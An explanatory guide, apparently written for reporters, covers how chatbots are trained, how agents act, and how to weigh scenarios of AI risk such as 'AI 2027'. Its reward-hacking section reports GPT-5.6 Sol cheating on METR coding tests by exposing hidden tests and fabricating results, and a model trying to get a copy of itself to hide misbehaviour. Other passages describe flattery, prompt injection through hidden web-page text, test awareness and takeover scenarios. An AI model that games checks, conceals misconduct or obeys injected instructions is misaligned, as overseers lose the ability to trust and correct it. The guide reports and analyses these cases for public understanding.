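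This procedure doesn't check whether Canberra is the capital. If the passage had said "Sydney", training would have raised the probability of "Sydney". When someone later uses the model, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. If it picked in proportion to the probabilities above, it would write "Sydney" two times out of three, as fluently as it would write the right answer. This is a good short explanation of why chatbots invent facts, and it corrects the common belief that they look up answers in a database.

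Developers track the same loss, averaged over text they have kept out of training. OpenAI gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. The company doesn't give the base of its logarithms. If it uses natural logarithms, as in the example, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. (The 1.41 for Canberra isn't comparable, because OpenAI measures the loss on its own computer code, which is more predictable than prose.)

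This record covers only pretraining. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them must therefore have come almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. An explanation built around "predicting the next word" leaves those stages out.

### Training on examples, preferences and tasks

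A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which doesn't always produce an answer. If somebody types a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers written by people or other models. This training uses the same prediction task on different text.

Next, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores turn into probabilities as they did for the three cities, so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method in 2022 and found that people preferred answers from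 a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model is trained to predict which answers raters will prefer, and raters don't always prefer true answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the update flattered users. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Better ratings can reduce flattery, but raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct can only reward it for looking correct. Raters are more likely to be in this position as the questions get harder.

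Developers don't need raters for problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often with long intermediate reasoning, and a program marks each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts pass, the average mark is 0.25. In a simplified version of a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, training makes every token in the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the six failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The model has no correct text to imitate at this stage. It can find methods that no person has written down, and training will strengthen them if the attempts that use them pass.

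Reinforcement learning is training on rewards, which can come from a reward model or from a program that marks answers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that developers already used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models. The gains were most striking where answers are easy to verify, and had come mostly without bigger training runs. That agrees with what thezvi inferred from OpenAI's losses.

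A program can't mark a model's work when success is vague or takes years to confirm. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recently added tasks that require judgement to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A reporter therefore shouldn't infer from a model's success in mathematics that it has good judgement, or from its poor judgement that it can't break into a computer, since a program can check whether a break-in worked.

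### From text to actions

A model on its own only produces text. An agent combines the model with an ordinary program called a harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools and the format for requesting them. If a user wants to move a meeting to Thursday, the model might first write a request to open the calendar. The harness detects the request, opens the calendar and adds its contents to the text. The model then continues the longer text, perhaps with a request to email the other participants. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the harness stops it.

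An AI agent's actions all begin as text, and how much damage the agent can do depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model. A model that would be harmless with access to a calendar could be dangerous with access to a company's bank account. A reporter who knows this can ask a company what its agent can do without a person's approval, which is a useful question that requires no mathematics.

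An AI agent receives both the user's instructions and the contents of web pages as text, so a sentence hidden on a page, such as "forward this inbox to the following address", may have the same effect as an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Agents are also more likely to fail at longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, which is one reason they can now complete longer tasks.

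AI agents still do some kinds of work much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a breakdown by type of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are the company's own estimates for its own staff's work, so they don't show how well an agent would perform in a hospital or a tax office.

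### Passing the test without doing the work

Training on tasks strengthens whatever behavior passes the check. Reward hacking means earning a high score, in training or in testing, in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a developer wants a function that identifies leap years, and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2025. A correct function applies the rules about dividing by 4, 100 and 400. Another function returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year. Both pass all three tests, so training based only on the test results will reward them equally, although the second will give the wrong answer for 2028.

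*GPT-5.6 Sol schummelt*, an article in a German online magazine, describes code that recognises the test cases and answers only those correctly, so it passes the tests even though the product is bad. Human programmers know this trick too. The developer can add another case to the tests, but any limited set of tests leaves room for another function of the same kind.

Reward hacking has already made a leading model hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to find the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the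 task ruled out. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| If METR counts cheating as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
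|---|---|---|
| Failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result, leaving the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

Journalists could report that the model handles tasks of a day and a half or of nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is misleading because the model found a way around the work in many of those attempts. The lowest could also be wrong, because the model might have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly if the loopholes had been closed. METR relied instead on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

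Reinforcement learning is the most obvious explanation for the cheating, but METR's post doesn't establish that it was the cause. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review was meant to check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for the model, quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). Fabricated results are already a problem for scientists who rely on them.

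METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that this treats good behaviour as a bad sign. METR answers that tests before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so. Measurement hasn't become easier since June. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

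### What developers can see inside a model

If tests can mislead, reading the system's code doesn't help much, because the code describes the model's structure and training procedure, and the same code could produce a helpful model or a harmful one from different data. The model's behaviour depends on its adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers can print out every weight, but none is labelled with what it does. When training made "Canberra" a more likely answer, it spread the change over a vast number of weights that are also used for other sentences. Individual units inside a model also often respond to several unrelated things.

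Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Their survey covers research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the calculations that produce it. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

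Researchers in the field have explained some model behaviours. In a well-known case, they gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found that some parts of the model detect that John appears twice, others use this to suppress his name, and others copy the remaining name, Mary, into the answer. To check such an explanation, researchers can record one part's activity while the model reads a different sentence, insert it while the model processes the original, and see whether the answer changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that this gives strong evidence of cause and effect but takes a lot of computation, while faster methods give more approximate answers.

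In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, candidate words for its ending were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also asked the model how it had added two numbers, and it described the method taught in schools, although it had used a different one. A reporter should therefore not treat a chatbot's account of how it works as evidence.

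These findings explain particular behaviours on particular texts. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Agents are harder to explain, partly because their input changes with every page they open. Finding one mechanism also doesn't rule out other, more harmful ones in the same model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research, and recommend combining it with tests of behaviour.

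Developers can explain exactly how they train a model and can partly explain some of its behaviours, so it is wrong to say that they know nothing about what happens inside it. But they can't yet inspect a finished model and certify how it will behave in every situation.

### Two arguments that leave out a step

A system that produces one word at a time can still do something dangerous. People who say "it only predicts the next word, so it cannot be dangerous" assume otherwise, though they rarely state that assumption. A chess program only chooses the next move, and it still beats the world champion. "Predicts the next word" describes the form of the output, not how much calculation goes into each word. When the model wrote the couplets, that calculation included the end of a line it had not started.

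The training goal doesn't limit what a model can learn, either. A model that can work out a proof will predict its next line better than one that can't, so pretraining favours such abilities when the model can learn them. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that he doesn't know which ones the next reduction will bring. That reduction may come soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Thezvi mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that this acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of text to test on.

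The argument also ignores what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards results rather than resemblance to human text, and the next word an agent produces may be part of a command that deletes a database. None of this shows that current systems are dangerous. A sceptic could make a stronger argument with a specific claim, such as that training on text and checkable tasks will never produce good long-term planning. That claim might be true, and researchers could test it, which they can't do with the original argument.

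Nobody fully understands how current AI systems work, but it does not follow that they will escape control. People can control things without fully understanding them, and medicine has many examples. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about 70 years when John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. People can also control an AI system by restricting its permissions, monitoring what it does and keeping the ability to shut it down. To escape control, a system would need some tendency to act against its operators' wishes and enough ability to get past their safeguards, and people's ignorance of how it works does not show that it has either.

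In June METR judged that current models' limited capabilities mattered more than their good behaviour in preventing a catastrophic loss of control. It expected behaviour to become more important as capabilities improve. The current limits are reassuring but may not last, and agents did get past some safeguards in 2026.

The comparison with aspirin is also limited, because aspirin works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being in a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. It would be more defensible to argue that, because developers don't fully understand their systems, they can't rule out some serious failures in advance. Estimating how likely those failures are would require separate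 evidence.

### One mechanism, two kinds of harm

The features of AI systems that cause harm today also appear in arguments about future risks, so a reporter can often explain a mechanism once and use the explanation for both. The entries on the right are risks that the mechanism makes more plausible, but each also depends on assumptions about how capable systems become and how people use them.

| Mechanism | Present harm | Future risk it bears on |
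|---|---|---|
| Pretraining rewards agreement with text, true or false | Invented facts in school essays, news articles and court filings | People come to rely on plausible work in fields where nobody can check it |
| Abilities appear that nobody planned | Criminals use a general-purpose model to write convincing fraud messages | A developer releases a model before discovering that it can help with serious attacks |
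| Preference training rewards what raters like | Flattery, and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs | Systems learn to satisfy supervisors who can no longer judge their work |
| Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check | Code that passes its tests but doesn't work, and fabricated results | A highly capable system pursues the measure of success at people's expense and conceals it |
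| A harness turns text into actions | Agents delete files or obey instructions hidden in web pages | A system acts against its operators faster than they can stop it |
| Developers can't read behaviour off the weights | Faults come to light only after release | Nobody can rule out a harmful tendency that tests fail to trigger |

The link between the two columns is strongest in the row on reinforcement learning, because METR observed the cheating in its own tests. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The link is weakest in the row on preference training. Flattery is common, but whether much more capable systems would mislead expert supervisors depends on how those experts work, and they could use other AI systems to help them check.

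### An explanation for a general reader

The following explanation takes up about 150 of the reporter's 1,000 words.

A chatbot begins as a program that predicts the next word in a text. Its developer runs it through a huge amount of writing, and after each prediction an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers inside it. Unless it searches the web, it does not look answers up, so a fluent answer can still be wrong. People then compare its answers, and further training favours the ones they prefer. It also trains on problems that a computer can mark, such as coding, and it sometimes finds a way to pass without solving them. Companies now connect these systems to tools, so their output can send an email or delete a file. Developers can test a system, but they cannot yet predict from its numbers what it will do in every new situation. This is a reason to ask what a system can access and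 who can stop it, though it does not prove that disaster is coming.

The opening sentence starts with a chatbot because most readers have seen one, and "begins as" keeps them from thinking that word prediction is the full explanation. The description of adjusting billions of numbers is meant to replace the idea that programmers wrote rules for every answer, and it prepares readers for the later point that nobody can simply read those numbers. The sentence about looking answers up corrects the most common mistake and, in doing so, explains a failure readers may have seen. It mentions web search because readers who have watched a chatbot cite websites would otherwise stop believing the explanation.

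The sentence about people's preferences shows that humans decide what the system should be like, so readers can ask who those humans were. The sentence about coding introduces reward hacking without the term. It uses "finds a way to pass" instead of "cheats", which would suggest a guilty conscience. Without the sentence on tools, readers would not know how a program that writes text could do anything else, and any scenario that followed would look like fiction.

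The sentence on testing states the limit of developers' knowledge, and mentions what they can do so that readers don't conclude developers are helpless. The final sentence keeps readers from assuming that this ignorance will lead to disaster, and gives them two questions to ask about any system they meet. If the reporter has to cut something, she should cut the sentence on preferences first, unless the article is about flattery or emotional dependence, where that sentence explains the most.

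## Judging whether a future scenario deserves public attention

A short explanation of how AI systems work leaves the reporter with about 850 of her 1,000 words. If she wants to use some of them on a future scenario, she has to choose among a great many, and she can't check any of them against past events. In the 2000s, philosophers argued about how to choose among scenarios for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. Their arguments apply to any technology that people discuss before it exists.

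### How an "if" turns into a "then"

The best-known attack on discussions of future scenarios is *If and Then*, in which Nordmann (2007) objected to arguments that start with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that needs attention now. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. People then shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions ageing research today is complicit in murder. The shorter version drops the "if", and with it the question of how likely the research is to succeed. Nordmann called this foreshortening the conditional. He blamed opponents of new technologies for it as much as enthusiasts, because condemning an imaginary device also treats it as real.

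Nordmann also objected that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what is already happening. While ethicists debated machines that might read thoughts, doctors were using electrodes deep in patients' brains to control tremors and relieve depression, and the electrodes could change a person's mood at the flick of a switch. He didn't measure whether the debate about thought-reading machines took attention away from the electrodes.

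The "if" in a scenario is especially easy to overlook when the scenario extends a trend. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words with their brain activity. The devices managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. At eight bits a letter, someone who speaks 150 five-letter words a minute produces 6,000 bits. The devices would have reached only 173 bits a minute in 2020 if they had kept gaining 9.5 bits a year, but would have passed 6,000 by 2013 if their speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years. Both curves fit the two measurements, so the date depended on which kind of growth was assumed, and nobody had defended that assumption.

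Nordmann accepted some warnings about the future, including those about global warming. He wrote that politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it. Reporters can make the same distinction, because a warning that extends a measured trend requires less faith than one that starts by assuming an invention.

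Nordmann's critique depends on somebody deciding which futures are incredible, and some of his own judgments have held up better than others. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a brain implant let a woman with a paralysing disease communicate at 62 words a minute. The implant decoded the mouth movements she was attempting, so Nordmann was right to distinguish such devices from mind-reading, but the workshop's hopes were less silly than he made them sound. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann had a point, since people can't prepare for everything that nobody has ruled out. But companies and governments now make decisions about that possibility, and readers who had ignored it since 2007 would be poorly prepared to judge those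 decisions.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book on nanotechnology, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The two machines then build two more, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are over 68 billion. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if their supply of chemicals had not run out long before. He warned that machines able to use ordinary matter could spread like pollen and destroy the living world. This danger became known as grey goo, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought it to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine.

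The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a first machine that could find materials and energy outdoors and copy itself with few errors. Nobody knew how to build one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no machine could place atoms as precisely as Drexler's plans required, which Drexler disputed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines that could survive on their own. Many popular versions of the story assumed that it would begin with an accident involving ordinary factory equipment, which had become much less likely.

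Also in 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence that such machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. They were more worried about very small manufactured particles, which people might breathe in, and recommended that safety law treat these as new substances. This resembles Nordmann's picture of a spectacular danger beside a more ordinary and more pressing one, but it doesn't show that the spectacular danger drew attention away from the other. The British government had commissioned the report in 2003, shortly after newspapers made grey goo famous, so the publicity may even have brought the particles more attention.

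Nordmann himself wanted more investigation of such visions. According to *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about a meeting he addressed, he recommended that a scientific academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, and that historians and statisticians review claims about exponential growth. He also wanted scientists to distinguish in public between what physics allows and what engineers can build. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) complained that people who made claims for nanotechnology had little incentive to check them and rarely had to answer for them later. They added that worries about the most futuristic visions could make people wary of unrelated work in the field too.

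### What the replies left standing

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists refused to discuss speculative developments, scientists would have to work without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would end. She thought the dispute over speculation was a distraction, because people should direct their concern where it protects or creates the most value. A terrible enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it is unlikely.

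This is a good answer to anyone who would discuss only probable events. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. But Roache's approach depends on probabilities that nobody has for a technology that doesn't exist. Suppose one danger is certain to harm 10,000 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming 10 million. The expected harm is 10,000 people in both cases. If the true chance of the second is 1 in 100,000, its expected harm falls to 100 people, and ethicists couldn't settle by debate which figure is right. Nordmann's complaint about the disappearing "if" therefore still applies, because an author who treats a guess as a fact in effect raises its probability to 1.

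In 2010 Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who studies the effects of technology, proposed replacing speculative nanoethics with an "explorative philosophy" of nanotechnology as a compromise. Early discussion can clarify concepts and examine how much anyone knows about a possible future, without immediately telling people what to do. The proposal gives researchers a reason to begin early while still requiring them to be honest about what they know, as Nordmann demanded. It leaves open when exploration should become a public warning. It also works better in a journal than in a newspaper, where readers may see only the headline and mistake an exploration for a forecast.

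In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) distinguishes four purposes for thinking about the future: predicting it, planning for it, exploring alternatives, and examining the assumptions behind other people's visions. He agrees with Nordmann that it is dangerous to treat anticipation as knowledge of what will come. He defends anticipation mainly as a way for many people, not just experts, to question whether a future is plausible and whether they want it. One reason to have such discussions early is the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known. The reporter can therefore write about a scenario by investigating how plausible it is, without endorsing it.

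### Four questions about a scenario

Each side in this exchange made a correct point that a reporter can turn into a question. The grey goo answers below are about the popular versions of the scenario, which were simpler than Drexler's.

| Question | Origin in the debate | Answer for grey goo |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scenario name a mechanism? | Nordmann's distinction between what physics allows and what people can build | In part: self-copying, but not how the machines would find energy and materials |
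| Does it state its conditional steps? | Nordmann's complaint about the disappearing "if" | No: most accounts went straight from the first machine to the dead planet |
| Does its author say what would count against it? | Nordmann and Rip's call for checks on promises | Rarely, although chemists could test some of the assumptions |
| Does it bear on a decision that is open now? | Roache's argument about value, and Nordmann's about scarce concern | Barely, beyond whether to pay for research; the particles already called for rules |

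Speakers often describe a scenario without explaining its mechanism, as guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast did. A reporter can usually get the explanation by asking "How would that happen?" until the answer is specific enough for an engineer or an economist to dispute. The answers don't depend on whether the scenario first appeared in a film.

The questions set no minimum probability, because Roache is right that severity matters too. One bad answer doesn't have to disqualify a scenario. A philosopher can learn a lot from a scenario that bears on no current decision, and a teacher can build a good lesson around one. A news article has less room, so a reporter who can't find a mechanism or an open decision should probably choose another scenario.

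### Multiplying the steps and adding the routes

An invented scenario in which an AI agent causes a long regional blackout within five years illustrates why the steps matter. Each figure is also invented and gives the chance of a step if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sell agents that can operate the switches of a power grid | 0.8 | 80% |
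| An electricity company puts one in control | 0.6 | 48% |
| The agent has learned a way to score well that would damage the grid | 0.5 | 24% |
| Tests fail to reveal it | 0.5 | 12% |
| Staff can't stop the agent before the power fails | 0.4 | 4.8% |

Four of the five steps each have at least an even chance of happening, but the chance that all five happen is 4.8%.

This multiplication is easy to miss in a vivid story. Details such as the control room, the agent's first strange command and the dark hospital make the story easier to picture, but each one can only make that exact sequence less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the problem in 1983. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. People gave the earthquake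 story a higher probability, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

A critic who refutes one story about a disaster has not ruled out the other ways it could happen. Suppose a critic goes through the table, arrives at 4.8%, and concludes that people needn't worry much about AI and blackouts. Criminals might also use an AI system to break into the grid's controls. If this second route is independent of the first and also has a 4.8% chance, the chance that neither happens is 0.952 × 0.952, or 90.6%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.4%. With ten such routes, it would be about 39%. Real routes are seldom fully independent, though. Both of these require capable AI systems, so slower progress would make both less likely.

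People can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage implied an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should be higher. The figures in the table are conditional for the same reason.

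Small disagreements about the steps can also change the result a lot. If every figure in the table were 0.1 higher, the result would be 11.3%, and if every figure were 0.1 lower, it would be 1.7%. A reporter shouldn't print such a result as a forecast unless someone has good evidence for the figures. The list of steps is more useful to readers than the result. It shows, for example, that the first route depends on an electricity company's decision to hand over control, which a regulator could restrict before anything goes wrong.

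### "AI 2027" and its grades

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published "AI 2027" in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research. It automates coding early in 2027 and has a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, by the end of that year. In one ending, the company slows down in time to keep control. In the other, it keeps racing, and AI systems whose goals never matched their makers' wipe out humanity.

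"AI 2027" does well on the first question, because it gives mechanisms for both the rapid progress and the loss of control. It also sets out its steps month by month, but this format makes them easy to misread. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that the team wrote down what it thought was most likely to happen next at each point. If each of ten steps had a 60% chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have only a 0.6% chance, so the events are unlikely to unfold exactly as written. Many other paths could still lead to a similar result.

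Building a scenario from the most likely length of each stage may also make its dates too early. Projects tend to run late by more than they finish early, so a stage's most likely length is usually shorter than its average length. If each of five stages most likely takes four months but takes six on average, the scenario lasts 20 months, while the average total is 30.

On the third question, "AI 2027" does better than almost any other scenario, because its dates and numbers made it possible to check. In February 2026 its authors did so themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). (The AI Futures Project is the organisation that published the scenario.)

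| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

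The forecasters averaged their results by category and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The average of the 15 individual predictions was 75%, but they trusted it less because seven concerned computing power. Both figures come from the same results, so the higher one doesn't mean that progress had sped up. One measure also depended on which version of the forecast they used. The length of coding task that AI systems complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published graph, which contained an error.

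The 65% grade measures the speed of progress relative to the scenario, not the probability that the scenario will come true. At that pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. The grades also cover only the scenario's early steps. High revenue and good coding scores are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would have the wrong goals or whether people would fail to stop it.

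The authors graded their own predictions, so they had an interest in the result, although they published their misses. Some grades also involved judgement. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low score for AI's contribution to research speed came mostly from a lower estimate of how large that contribution had been initially. Critics had objected in 2025 that the forecasting model behind the scenario mostly restated its authors' assumptions, and so gave people who doubted an early explosion in AI capabilities little reason to change their minds.

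Nine months after the grading, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had changed their view considerably. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that, if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of "AI 2027". They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI systems.

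Their subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the "if" that appears in their first paragraph. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) covered the wave of revised forecasts under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" replaces a whole chain of conditions, and many readers won't read past the headline.

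Some people who take the scenario seriously do not accept the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible, and recommends plans that would also work if it came later. The forecasts shifted to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, so a reporter who quotes one should say when it was made and what would change it.

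The scenario also bears on current decisions. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 AI company employees backed the July 2026 letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP reads the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good response. "AI 2027" makes the first two claims easier to understand, but it can't establish the third, which depends on whether governments could use such an option well.

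### "AI as Normal Technology"

Scenarios of slow change are predictions too, so the same four questions apply to them. Reporters often treat these scenarios as common sense and scenarios of rapid change as speculation. "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents a scenario of slow change and compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect large effects on the economy and society, but over decades.

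Narayanan and Kapoor base their scenario on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the places that could use it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work. The last stage is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of highly capable systems through familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on access.

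The mechanism is clear and has good historical support, but one condition in the argument needs more attention. Hospitals and tax offices may adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can use its own systems for research as soon as they work. Slow diffusion would limit the danger from such systems only if research also met bottlenecks, or if the systems could do little harm before they spread. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that real-world experiments and other constraints will slow research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence against a strong version of that claim. The estimate isn't evidence against slow adoption elsewhere, and a company that makes progress twice as fast may still be a long way from superintelligence.

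The third question is hardest for supporters of the slower scenario, because the events of a single year can rarely disprove a forecast about decades. "AI 2027", by contrast, predicted a test score that could be checked within months. This gives the slower scenario an unfair advantage in public debate, since its supporters seldom have to admit that they missed a date. The AI Futures Project published a critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in July 2025, but the two sides later agreed on a useful test. In a joint article that November, members of both groups wrote that "strong AGI", an AI system with roughly human abilities across the board, would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. A reporter can therefore ask supporters of either view what they would expect to see in the next two years if they were wrong.

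The essay does well on the last question. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong, and they warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would create new dangers. Some resilience measures, such as better defences against cyberattacks, would help under both scenarios, so they are a good subject for a writer who can't decide which scenario to believe. By contrast, one scenario is a reason to restrict who may develop advanced AI, and the other is a reason not to.

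### Asking gradual scenarios for their mechanisms

In other scenarios, people lose influence little by little as AI systems take over work, culture and administration, without a superintelligence seizing power. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. Atoosa Kasirzadeh described how smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could accumulate until society collapses. These accounts can seem easier to believe because they don't depend on some of the assumptions behind a sudden takeover.

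Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out how societies respond. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, with each loss of human influence leading to another while people hardly resist. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may soften the loss of jobs, while China's government can control both the use of AI and what people read about it.

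Jedlička is asking for more steps in the sequence. If a scenario needs people to lose their jobs, then lose political influence, and then fail to win it back, it must also explain why they fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain this in part by suggesting that governments equipped with AI could keep a revolt under control, but Jedlička finds their treatment of conflict too brief. His own examples do not prove that resistance would succeed, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect.

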